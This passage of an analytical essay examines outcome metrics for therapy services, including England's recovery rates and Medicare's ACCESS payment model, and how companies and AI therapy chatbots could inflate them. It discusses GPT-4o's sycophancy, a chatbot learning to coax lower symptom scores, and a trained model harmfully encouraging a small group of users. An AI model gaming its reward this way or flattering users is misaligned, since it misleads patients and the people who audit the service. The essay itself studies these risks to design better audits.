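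Therapists also have professional duties and colleagues to restrain them. A therapist whose manager suggests filling in a form for an absent patient knows this is wrong and can refuse, report it, or at least disclose it in an anonymous survey. The GPT-4o update suggests that a new reward can weaken a chatbot's restraints without anyone deciding to remove them.

A chatbot is easier to supervise than a therapist in other ways. A company can keep every conversation its chatbot has, and it can run experiments that nobody could run on a therapist. Williams and colleagues tested the same model on pairs of users who differed in only one trait and compared the replies. The therapy company could likewise simulate two users who differ only in how depressed they are, and check whether the chatbot gives the more depressed one less reason to come back.

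The largest difference may be scale. A therapist with a bad habit affects a few dozen patients at a time, and the therapist in the next room may not share it. GPT-4o became sycophantic in a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Variation between English services also gave researchers something to compare, which they would lack if everyone used the same chatbot.

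A company can at least correct a model quickly, provided somebody notices the problem. OpenAI's full return to the earlier version took about 24 hours, whereas changing the habits of several thousand therapists would take years. Expert testers could feel that GPT-4o was slightly off, and anyone could see the flattery in its replies. It would be harder to notice that a chatbot had learned to get people to report lower symptom scores, because the company's figures would show a rising recovery rate.

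## AI services paid for or audited on outcome rates

A recovery rate can distort an AI service even if the model never learns from it. If a company freezes its chatbot so that users' scores don't change how it talks, staff still decide whom to enrol, which version to run, when to send the questionnaire and whom to refer elsewhere. Any of these decisions can raise the recovery rate without making anyone healthier, and the company has a reason to use them that way if its fees or its place on an approved list depend on the rate.

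### How a company can raise its rate

Enrolment is probably the easiest thing for a company to change. An advertisement aimed at people who have just lost a job will attract users with better prospects than one aimed at people who have been depressed for years. A company that advertises selectively doesn't have to refuse anyone, whereas an English service has to assess whoever refers themselves, so refusing the people it doesn't want leaves a record.

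Choosing between versions of the chatbot comes closest to training. Suppose the company tests two versions on 400 similar users each. Both give the same therapy, but one sends the final questionnaire on a fixed day and the other sends it after a conversation that went well. If their underlying rates of recorded recovery are 50% and 60%, the second version will score higher in more than 99% of such tests. The product team releases it, perhaps believing that it gives better therapy. The model was not trained on the scores, but the company has selected a habit that such training would have reinforced.

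Small tests can also mislead the company when it compares several versions of its product. If it tries ten versions on 100 users each, and every version has a true recovery rate of 50%, the best will score about 58% on average through luck alone. A company that shows a purchaser only that result overstates what the product can do, although the rate should fall back towards 50% as more people use it.

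The same financial pressure can also improve the service. A company that needs more recoveries may fix a confusing exercise, call people who have stopped logging in, or hire better clinicians. Which response pays best depends on the contract's terms.

### Medicare's ACCESS model

On 5 July 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions), a ten-year test of this kind of contract. CMS (2025) argued that payment had not kept pace with technology-enabled care, which limited patients' and clinicians' access to it. Medicare usually pays for particular activities, such as consultations. Under ACCESS, an organisation instead receives a fixed sum for managing a patient's condition for 12 months, and earns the full amount only if enough patients do well.

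CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* allows organisations to use AI to assist clinicians, or to use software that delivers treatment directly under a clinician's oversight. Each organisation must appoint a physician as medical director. CMS notes that outcome-based pricing is already spreading among AI services, because treating one more person costs them little, so they can afford to risk part of the fee.

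Some of this software may not yet have authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* describes TEMPO, a pilot the FDA runs alongside ACCESS. Under TEMPO, a manufacturer can ask the FDA not to enforce the requirement for premarket authorisation while ACCESS patients use its device. The organisation treating them must tell them that the device is in a pilot, and must follow any plan for limiting risks and collecting data that the manufacturer has discussed with the FDA. The data may later support an application for authorisation, so a company in both schemes could want good results from the same patients both to earn ACCESS payments and to get its device authorised.

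ACCESS began with four clinical tracks. The behavioural health track covers depression and anxiety, and it uses the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, as England does.

### Who counts as a success

To enter the first year of treatment, a patient needs a score of at least 10 on one of the two questionnaires. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets a target for each questionnaire that depends on the patient's first score:

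| First score | PHQ-9 target | GAD-7 target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Fall by at least 5 points | Fall by at least 4 points |
| Below 10 | Finish below 10 | Finish below 10 |

The patient has to meet both targets. The organisation must also ask the patient, in a single question, how much better or worse they feel since treatment began. Any answer is enough for payment, because CMS is collecting them to check whether the targets reflect changes that patients notice.

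The table compares these targets using Amira, Brian and Carol, the invented patients who illustrated England's definitions. It also includes a version of Carol whose anxiety rises, and a new patient, Joan.

| Patient | PHQ-9 | GAD-7 | Reliable improvement (England) | Reliable recovery (England) | ACCESS success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 10 to 9 | 5 to 5 | No | No | No |
| Brian | 24 to 12 | 5 to 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
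| Carol | 18 to 7 | 5 to 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carol, with rising anxiety | 18 to 7 | 5 to 9 | No | No | Yes |
| Joan | 20 to 13 | 14 to 11 | Yes | No | No |

Brian succeeds under ACCESS because a patient who starts at 10 or more doesn't have to finish below any threshold. CMS chose targets relative to the starting point partly to give organisations less reason to avoid people who are far from well. Joan fails because her anxiety fell by only 3 points, even though her depression improved a good deal.

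Because the dividing line is at 10, someone who starts with an anxiety score of 9 can stay at 9, while someone who starts at 10 has to fall to 6. An organisation looking for easy successes would therefore want people with high depression scores and anxiety scores just below 10.

These rules also change which patients regression to the mean helps most, from those just above the threshold under England's original recovery rule to those with the highest scores. With the invented values used earlier, a person who scores 24 on the PHQ-9 can expect to score 19.2 next time without treatment. That fall of 4.8 points is almost enough to meet the target. A person who scores 12 can expect to fall by only 1.2 points.

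Organisations may not be able to enrol many people with very high depression scores, the patients whom the payment targets favour. CMS excludes anyone with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, bipolar I disorder or a severe eating disorder, among other conditions, and organisations can propose further exclusions for its approval. These rules keep people away from services that could not look after them safely, but they may also exclude many people with very high depression scores, who are more likely to have suicidal thoughts.

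### What one more success earns

The full price is $180 for a patient's first year and $90 for a follow-on year. Medicare pays 80% of this, or $144 and $72, and the patient owes the rest unless the organisation waives it for everyone. Medicare pays its share monthly until it has paid half, then withholds the remainder until the year ends.

In CMS's *Financial Structure and Clinical Performance Webinar* (2026), the success rate is the number of patients who met every target, divided by all the enrolled patients who count. An organisation needs a rate of 50% for full payment. If it falls short, it earns

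share of full payment = success rate ÷ 50%

but CMS never cuts the payment by more than half. For an organisation with 100 first-year patients, and leaving aside what the patients themselves owe, Medicare would pay:

| Success rate | Share of full payment | Medicare pays per patient | Medicare pays in total | One more success adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | $72.00 | $7,200 | $0 |
| 30% | 60% | $86.40 | $8,640 | $288 |
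| 50% | 100% | $144.00 | $14,400 | $0 |
| 70% | 100% | $144.00 | $14,400 | $0 |

When an organisation's success rate is between 25% and 50%, one more success earns it $288, because the payment rises for all 100 patients. That is twice Medicare's full payment for one patient. An organisation at 20% would earn nothing extra from its next five successes. An organisation at 50% already receives the full payment, so it earns no more for helping the other half of its patients. In the follow-on year, every dollar figure in the table is half as large.

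American job centres faced a similar pattern, and they changed when they closed cases depending on how close they were to their standard. An ACCESS organisation might likewise spend more on its patients when its rate is around 45% than when it is 20% or 65%. But it also has other reasons to do well, because CMS can remove poor performers and will publish each organisation's results, so a rate of 70% could attract more patients than a rate of 50%. CMS had also planned to raise the threshold after an organisation's first year, but has now fixed it at 50% for everyone until the end of 2027.

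The formula also seems to pool first-year and follow-on patients. People who score below 10 on both questionnaires can go straight into the follow-on tier if a provider refers them and their records show depression in the past 18 months. They count as successes if they stay below 10 on both. If an organisation with a 40% success rate among 100 first-year patients adds 40 of these healthier people, and 80% of them succeed, its overall rate rises to 51%. Medicare then pays $2,880 more for the first 100 patients, though their care and results haven't changed, plus $2,880 for the 40 new ones.

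### When the organisation reports the scores

An organisation has 60 days from enrolment to submit a patient's first scores, and the questionnaires can be up to 15 days old. If it submits nothing, the patient leaves the scheme. The organisation loses the fees, but it can presumably avoid counting patients who look unlikely to improve, much as England's recovery rate leaves out people who come only once.

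CMS accepts final scores over a much longer period, from 185 to 425 days after enrolment, and a success stands even if the patient later gets worse. Dana, whose depression never changes, could join on a bad day with a PHQ-9 score of 14 and low anxiety, and would then need a 9 or less to succeed. If the organisation gave her the questionnaire every month from day 185 and submitted the first score that met the target, six readings would raise her chance of success from 23% to 79%, as in the discharge example. Treating the readings as independent is safer here than it was for weekly scores, because a good spell is less likely to last a month than a week.

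In its request for applications, CMS at first required final results at the end of the year even for patients who had met their targets earlier, to make sure the improvement lasted. It may have relaxed this rule because a patient who feels well after seven months may stop answering messages, and a missing final score counts as a failure. CMS will still use later scores for monitoring and audits, so it could notice an organisation whose patients regularly got worse soon after it reported success.

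Counting missing scores as failures removes one of the simplest ways to cheat. An organisation gains nothing by losing the questionnaires of people who leave the scheme or lose contact, because those people stay in the calculation. But it also gains little by chasing a questionnaire that is likely to show a poor score, since that would count as a failure too. It might send five reminders to a patient who seems much better and one to a patient who doesn't. The success rate would count both patients correctly, but nobody would know how badly the second was doing.

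### Referring patients elsewhere

An organisation can also lose money if its patients start certain kinds of treatment with another Medicare provider. The behavioural health list covers psychiatric diagnostic evaluations, the start of collaborative psychiatric care, digital treatment devices and remote monitoring set-up. CMS treats these as substitutes for care it already pays the organisation to provide.

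The organisation keeps its full payment if at least 90% of its patients do without these services. Below that, the payment is

share of full payment = share of patients without substitute services ÷ 90%

with a maximum cut of 25%. Of 100 first-year patients, ten could see a psychiatrist for an evaluation at no cost to the organisation. The eleventh would cost it $160, more than Medicare pays in full for one patient.

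CMS applies only the larger of the two cuts. An organisation with 100 patients and a 40% success rate already loses 20% of its payment, so it loses nothing more for outside services until over 28 patients have used them. The cut for outside services therefore puts the most pressure on organisations that are otherwise doing well.

A patient who moves to a specialist may also end the year without a final score and count as a failure. Organisations must still refer patients whose needs go beyond what they can offer, and the 10% allowance gives them some room to do so. But an organisation close to the limit has a financial reason to wait a little longer before referring someone, and the delay could seriously affect a patient who is getting worse.

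The original list also included the start of individual psychotherapy, but CMS has since removed it. An organisation can now send a patient to an outside therapist, whom Medicare pays separately, and count any improvement as its own success. It can't do this if the therapist begins with a formal diagnostic evaluation, which is still on the list. The patient may well benefit, but the organisation would earn a fee for results that the therapist produced.

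### How the rules differ from England's

| | England's programme | ACCESS behavioural health track |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score needed | 10 on the PHQ-9 or 8 on the GAD-7, to count towards recovery | 10 on either, for the first year |
| Main test of success | Reliable improvement or reliable recovery | A target for each questionnaire, based on the first score |
| People who leave early | Left out if they go before a second session | Counted as failures once enrolled with first scores |
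| Missing final score | The last available score counts | Failure |
| Timing of the final score | The last session with a score | About 6 to 14 months after enrolment |
| Treatment elsewhere | No direct effect | Can reduce payment |
| Money | National standards, with payment for outcomes in some areas | Up to half of Medicare's payment at risk |
| Comparison group | None | A random share of applicants |
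| Published results | Simple rates for each service | Rates adjusted for patients' risks |

A 50% threshold is harder to reach when the rate counts everyone who starts treatment, not only those who complete it. In England, about 55% of people who start with the programme complete a course, and 67.8% of those reliably improve. If no one else improved, the rate among everyone who started would be about 37%, and a provider with that rate would receive roughly three-quarters of the full payment under ACCESS. The comparison is rough, because the definitions of improvement differ and Medicare's patients are mostly older.

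Payment also had less influence in England, even under the 2018 payment rule. The sums per patient are small in ACCESS too, but a company that treats thousands of people with software could depend on them.

ACCESS has tighter rules about the questionnaires. Practitioners in England sometimes reworded the PHQ-9 over the telephone, but CMS forbids any change to the wording, question order or answer options. It also bans preselected answers, asks for screenshots of what patients see, and can recover payments if an organisation can't show where a score came from. These rules don't stop a chatbot from encouraging a patient just before the questionnaire arrives.

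CMS doesn't require separate scales for conditions such as social anxiety disorder, so an organisation can't gain by leaving one out, as an English service could with Gareth. But it is also less likely to notice that a patient with social anxiety is still avoiding other people.

### Participation, expansion and objections

*New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume* (Payerchin, 2026) reports that CMS had accepted 160 organisations across the four tracks by mid-September 2026, including virtual clinics, app developers and makers of wearable devices. Insurers covering 165 million Americans have pledged to adopt similar payment methods, which would extend the effects of these targets well beyond Medicare.

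The scheme is also growing. In September, CMS announced new tracks, starting in spring 2027, for heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, substance use disorders and quitting tobacco, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*. Payerchin describes the substance use care as part of the behavioural health track. By late November, Medicare patients were receiving letters about the scheme, according to a notice to pharmacists, NCPA's *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026). CMS has published a plan for AI in clinical care that proposes paying for results in managing chronic disease, with ACCESS as one way to do so. Bettelheim (2026), in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI*, adds that the administration wants to extend ACCESS to primary care.

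The main published objections concern organisations' readiness. Barr (2026), in *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act*, argues that CMS is adding financial risk faster than many providers can build the data systems they need to succeed. Milliman, a consultancy, advises technology companies to weigh access to Medicare's patients against the burden of operating and reporting under ACCESS. If Barr is right, ACCESS may favour companies with strong data teams. Those companies are well placed to improve their care, but also to find out which patients and reporting dates raise their success rates.

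Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, argued for the scheme at its September launch event, saying, "When we pay for activity instead of outcomes, we get more activity." That is a fair criticism of ordinary Medicare payment, which gives a company no financial reason to care whether a patient's depression lifts, so even a flawed outcome payment may be better.

There are no results yet to settle the question. Someone who enrolled on the first day can't have a final score before early January 2027, and the first full year of treatment ends in July. Under the rules, an organisation could raise its rate without improving care, but nobody has shown that any has done so.

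### What an auditor cannot see in a rate

Two companies could both report a 50% success rate even if one enrols people soon after a crisis, when many would improve without help. An auditor who sees only that rate can't tell how much of it is due to the service, and the same is true of England's recovery rate.

A rise in the rate can be just as hard to interpret. When an English service adds software to ordinary therapy, as Kent and Medway did with its waiting-list app, its recovery rate could rise because the software teaches people something useful, or because it leads people with poor prospects to drop out before their second session.

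A yearly rate can also hide a change in the product. If a company replaces its chatbot in July and the success rate falls from 60% to 40%, the figure for the year may be 50%. By the time an auditor sees that figure, the company could be selling a much worse service than the one that produced most of the successes.

Serious harm to a few people is even harder to detect. Suppose a therapy chatbot has 1,000 users and gives harmful encouragement to 2% of them, as the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to do. If half of those 20 people would otherwise have got better, the success rate falls from 50% to 49%. Chance alone could easily move the rate by 3 points in either direction, so the auditor would have no reason to look further.

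Besides the outcome rate, CMS will receive patients' scores from the start, each quarter and the end of treatment, and records of the other care that Medicare paid for. It could check whether patients got worse after an early success, or whether people whose PHQ-9 scores fell by 5 points also said they felt better. But it won't see the versions of a chatbot that a company tried and dropped, or the people the company's advertisements were designed not to reach. If a patient like Iris has learned to give low answers on the PHQ-9, she may well also say she feels better.

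The control groups can show how patients would have done without the service, which England's figures can't. In the first year, CMS will randomly assign about one applicant in ten to continue with ordinary Medicare care, and those people can't join that track for 12 months. Because assignment is random, a company's choice of whom to attract can't explain a difference between the groups.

That comparison will probably measure effects on medical costs better than effects on symptoms. CMS assigns people when an organisation checks their eligibility, before the organisation has to submit any scores, so people in the control group may never complete a PHQ-9 unless the evaluators survey them. The comparison will also measure the effect of the whole scheme better than the effect of any one company. If 200 people apply to a small company, only about 20 will be in its control group. With so few, chance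 could move the measured difference in success rates by more than 20 percentage points in either direction, too much to tell a good chatbot from an ineffective one.

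## Changing the metric to reduce the distortions

Most of the distortions in England's programme depend on a particular rule for calculating the recovery rate, so changing the rule can reduce them. But every change has a drawback, and most give services a new way to improve their figures.

### Counting everyone who starts

When a recovery rate covers only people who finish treatment, a service can benefit from losing patients early. Two invented services show how much this can matter:

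| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Started treatment | 200 | 200 |
| Finished a course | 100 | 160 |
| Recovered | 60 | 80 |
| Recoveries as a share of finishers | 60% | 50% |
| Recoveries as a share of starters | 30% | 40% |

Service A has the better official rate, but B recorded 20 more recoveries from the same number of people. B has the higher intention-to-treat rate, which divides recoveries by the number of people who start therapy. Burke and colleagues hope this measure would push services to adapt to the people most likely to leave. England's official indicator, NICE's *Depression and anxiety*, still counts only people who completed their therapy.

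The difficulty is that the people who left early have no final scores, and an intention-to-treat rate normally counts them all as failures. Suppose instead that a proportion *x* of them recovered, and that *x* is the same at both services. The rates become

A: (60 + 100*x*) ÷ 200  B: (80 + 40*x*) ÷ 200

These are equal when *x* is one third. If more than a third of the early leavers got better, A is ahead after all. *Improving access to psychological therapy* reports that people without final scores in the Doncaster and Newham pilots had improved less. B is therefore probably the better service, although those people had all attended at least twice, so they aren't quite the same group as the early leavers.

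Counting every early leaver as a failure is also unfair to services that rightly send people elsewhere. Of the 571 people in Doncaster who came only once, 44% agreed with the service that they needed no more treatment, 22% refused more treatment, and 34% stopped coming. If about 90% of them started at caseness, like Doncaster's patients in general, counting them all as failures lowers the site's recovery rate from 56% to about 42%. Leaving out the agreed endings raises it to about 47%. A service could gain up to five points by recording more endings as agreed, so an auditor would have to check a sample of them.

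### Choosing the date of the final score

Taking the final score on a fixed date, whether or not treatment has ended, prevents services from stopping treatment when a patient has a good week. This reduces Dana's chance of a false recovery from 79% to 23%.

But someone then has to get answers from people who no longer attend. In a randomised trial of Prompt Mental Health Care, a Norwegian programme modelled on England's, 62.4% of the people offered the programme answered the six-month questionnaires, compared with 45.0% of the comparison group (Smith, Clark and colleagues, 2025, *Cost–benefit of IAPT Norway and effects on work-related outcomes*). If 62.4% of patients answer and half of those have recovered, the true recovery rate could be from 31% to 69%. A service could use the last session's score when a patient doesn't reply, but it would then have little reason to chase anyone whose last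 score was low enough to count as recovered.

Services that know the measurement date in advance may also make a last-minute effort. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, studied the targets that the government set for the English NHS in the early 2000s. Each organisation received a published star rating, and managers with poor results risked losing their jobs. Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. Surveys by the British Medical Association found that many hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring them. A therapy service could similarly crowd its sessions into the weeks before the final questionnaire.

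Bevan and Hood suggest making the monitoring partly random, with public rules but no advance notice of the details. A therapy service might know that the final score will be taken between weeks 12 and 24, but not in which week. This would make cramming harder, but some patients would still be halfway through a long course when they got the questionnaire, so the recovery rate would understate what their treatment eventually achieved.

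### Following patients up later

Follow-up after treatment shows whether a recovery lasted. About ten months after treatment, on average, the recovery rate among people who replied was 50% in Doncaster, down from 56%, and 42% in Newham, down from 57%. But only 51% of those contacted in Doncaster and 36% in Newham replied. The Doncaster respondents had finished treatment with lower depression scores than the full group, so the rate for the full group was probably below 50%. In Newham it could have been anywhere from about 15% to 79%, depending on how many of the people who didn't reply were recovered.

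Public records avoid this problem because nobody has to fill in a form. Smith and colleagues linked 95.3% of the people in the Norwegian trial to official registers of income and benefits. People offered the programme were more likely than the comparison group to be working without benefits in each year from 2019 to 2022. The registers showed no sign of an effect in 2018, the first year after the trial's treatment period, so a purchaser who looked only at that year would have concluded that therapy had no effect on employment.

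The trial also gives some support for using symptom scores as an early guide to later work outcomes. The researchers estimated that lower symptoms at six months accounted for 47–77% of the effect on work in the later years. But the trial recruited fewer people than planned, and small trials that find an effect tend to overestimate it.

Employment would be a poor measure for comparing individual services. It depends on the local economy, and paying services for it would give them a reason to prefer patients who are nearly ready to work. The effects of following people up can also end at the follow-up date, as they did at the American job centres.

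### Adjusting for the mix of patients

Case-mix adjustment compares a service's results with what one would expect for patients like its own. A simple version is

adjusted rate = national rate × (actual recoveries ÷ expected recoveries)

The expected number of recoveries is the sum of each patient's chance of recovery, based on similar patients elsewhere. The invented service described earlier raised its recovery rate from 38.3% to 49.9% by swapping severe patients for mild ones. Its expected recoveries rise by the same amount, so its adjusted rate doesn't change. If it had achieved 42 recoveries instead of the expected 38.3 in the year with more severe patients, its adjusted rate would have been about 55%, compared with a national rate of 50%.

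The hard part is deciding what to adjust for. Age and starting severity are reasonable choices because treatment can't have affected them. Stochl and colleagues also tested whether therapy intensity, the gap between sessions and therapists' caseloads predicted outcomes. Services largely control these, so adjusting for them would excuse a service that saw its patients too rarely.

It is harder to decide whether to adjust for deprivation. Poorer areas have lower recovery rates, but Clark and colleagues found that the apparent effect of deprivation roughly halved once they accounted for waiting times, missed appointments and other features of services. Part of that effect may therefore reflect how services in poorer areas operate. Fully adjusting for deprivation would hide this, so it makes sense to publish the unadjusted rate as well.

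Researchers have not settled on a method for calculating expected results. *Different Approaches for Case-Mix Adjustment of Patient-Reported Outcomes to Compare Healthcare Providers* reviews 11 studies and finds that their methods differed considerably. One study apparently ranked providers on the expected results alone, so a provider with younger or healthier patients would always rank higher, regardless of the quality of its care. Such mistakes can cost providers money when insurers buy care based on performance. According to *Bias through selective inclusion and attrition*, a 2006 Dutch law meant insurers were supposed to buy care on price and performance, and the Netherlands began comparing mental health providers' outcomes nationally in 2010.

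Bevan and Hood argue that adjustment cannot fix published death rates for surgeons. Only about 2% of patients die, so one extra death can greatly change a surgeon's rate for the year, and there is anecdotal evidence that publication made surgeons reluctant to operate on high-risk patients. Recovery rates in therapy are less sensitive to single cases because about half of patients recover, and one more failure among a thousand barely changes the rate. But adjusted figures for an individual therapist with 40 patients would still depend a good deal on luck.

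Adjustment also gives services a reason to record high starting scores. If a service gives the first questionnaire on a particularly bad day for the patient and records a 20 instead of a 19, the patient moves into the severe group and the service's expected result under the formula falls.

### Rewarding the size of the change

Rewarding the size of the improvement gives credit for patients like Brian, but it also makes severe patients more attractive than mild ones.

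The choice of metric can also affect how long treatment lasts. Wheeler and colleagues point out that if services stop once a patient counts as a success, patients with mild symptoms will get the shortest treatment under a recovery threshold. If success requires a large fall in score, services will probably treat these patients for longer. Which metric is better depends on whom the service is meant to help.

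A service could also earn credit for each point of improvement, with no cut-off. One lucky point would then matter much less, but the service could still gain by choosing when to stop. If the errors in Dana's weekly scores are independent, a service that times the stop well within six weeks can lower her final score by about 2 points on average. Rewarding the size of the change therefore works best when the service doesn't control the final date.

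### Having someone else collect the scores

The four-hour target shows how far an organisation's own figures can differ from what patients report. In 2004/05, hospitals reported dealing with 96% of emergency patients within four hours. In an independent survey, 77% of patients said they had been dealt with in that time. Patients may misremember how long they waited, and survey respondents may not be typical, so the 19-point gap isn't a measure of cheating.

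Ambulance records show clearer signs of manipulation. Ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to get them under the limit. Some services' records had a spike at eight minutes and few responses just after it. In therapy, a similar cluster of final scores just below 10 would suggest early discharge.

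If a separate assessor collects the scores, therapists can't reword questions, choose a good moment to ask them or fill in a form for an absent patient. Therapists would still need their own scores at each session to guide treatment, so patients would have more forms to fill in. The assessor also has to be independent of everyone who wants good results. Bevan and Hood cite the Soviet Union, where officials supervising factories were judged on the same production figures as the factories, and so tolerated or even encouraged false reports. A purchaser that has promised to show savings from AI therapy could have a similar interest in a high recovery rate.

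Inspection visits can reveal things that questionnaires miss. In American and Australian nursing homes, inspectors almost always get a useful tip-off from a member of staff. An inspector visiting an AI company could ask which versions the company dropped and why.

### Comparing with a randomly chosen group

None of these changes shows how many patients would have recovered anyway, but a randomised comparison can, and the Norwegian programme is similar enough to England's to give some idea. *Long-term outcomes of Prompt Mental Health Care* (Sæther, Knapstad and colleagues, 2020) reports reliable recovery after 12 months in 59.4% of people offered the programme and 36.6% of those given usual care. The programme therefore seems to have added about 23 percentage points to the recovery rate, and well over half of the recoveries would probably have happened without it.

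Usual care could mean seeing a family doctor or a psychologist, and 58.7% of those in the comparison group who answered at six months had received some help. The gap between the groups might have been larger if the comparison group had received none. The gap might also overstate the improvement in health if treated patients had become more inclined to give encouraging answers. Registers of work and benefits are a useful check on that.

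To detect a 10-point difference reliably when about half of patients recover, such a trial needs roughly 400 people in each group. England's average local service had 2,567 patients finish treatment in 2015/16, enough for such a trial, but it would have to withhold or delay treatment for 400 of them. Medicare's ACCESS scheme assigns a small share of applicants to a control group, which is more practical for judging a whole scheme than for judging a single company.

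### Why a good audit measure can be a bad reward

People who respond to an audit try a few changes a year and often overlook small gains. Training tests far more variations and, with enough data, reinforces even small advantages.

The chatbot's remark about hard work raised recorded recovery by 10 percentage points and, in the simple model of training, spread from 10% of courses to 90% in about 24 rounds. If a separate questionnaire given on a random date cut that advantage to 2 points, an auditor could reasonably ignore the difference. Training would still spread the remark to 90% of courses if each round included enough users for the difference to show, but it would take about 112 rounds rather than 24.

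One reason to keep some outcome measures out of training altogether is that a measure can lose its value once people know about it. Bevan and Hood give the example of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. Statistical monitoring of deaths, applied to the old records, would have picked him out in 1988. But Shipman seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion, so he would probably have stayed below the monitoring threshold if he had known it.

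A therapy company could train its chatbot on weekly symptom scores and save independent interviews for checking the result. If the scores improve but the interview results don't, something has gone wrong. The check weakens each time the company uses it to choose between versions of the chatbot, because the company is then selecting for good interview results, including lucky ones. The check also has to measure the right thing. Williams and colleagues' tests for flattery and toxic language missed the harm their therapy chatbot did to a small group of users.

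The changes to the metric differ in how well they suit the two uses:

| Change | As an audit standard | As a training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Count everyone who starts | Good, if auditors check agreed endings | Good only if a clinician handles referrals elsewhere |
| Random final date | Good, if most people reply | Good, if separate software sends the questionnaire |
| Later follow-up | Good, but slow | Too slow, so better kept for checking |
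| Case-mix adjustment | Good, with the unadjusted rate alongside | Useful, if the chatbot can't influence starting scores |
| Size of change | Good, if the service doesn't choose the date | Gives more information than a 0 or 1, but still rewards influence over answers |
| Separate assessor | Very useful | Useful, but the chatbot can still influence answers beforehand |
| Random comparison group | Best way to show benefit | Little direct use |

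A comparison group does little to improve training because its average is a single number. Subtracting that average, 37%, from every reward doesn't change which conversations score higher, so the chatbot learns the same habits.

### The case for a simple public rate

Making a measure harder to game usually makes it harder to understand. A manager whose recovery rate falls from 50% to 45% knows that a smaller share of patients is recovering and can start looking for the reason. If an adjusted rate falls by the same amount, the cause might be worse treatment, a change in the patients or a revision to the statistical model. Staff are unlikely to improve their work in response to a figure they don't understand.

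The NHS targets were simple, and some of them seem to have done a lot of good. The share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004, and the National Audit Office found that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied. In March 2003, almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission. In the other UK countries, which had no star ratings, the share of waiting patients who had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. LSE, Bevan's university, quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins as having no doubt that the targets worked, because they made managers concentrate on waiting times.

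Clark and colleagues similarly argue for publishing therapy outcomes, because patients can see how their local service performs and services can compare themselves with others and learn from them. If the NHS had waited for a measure that nobody could game, it might still have no national figures.

But gaming that looks minor in the statistics can do serious harm. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Bevan and Hood accept that reported performance improved dramatically, but say nobody knows how much was real because nobody systematically checked the data.

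The simple recovery rate is worth keeping for England's programme, alongside a published figure for the share of everyone starting treatment who recovers. That second figure needs no statistical model and is easy to understand. The argument for simplicity is much weaker when training an AI system, because patients and managers don't need to understand the reward, and the system may learn to exploit weaknesses in the metric that a busy manager would never notice.
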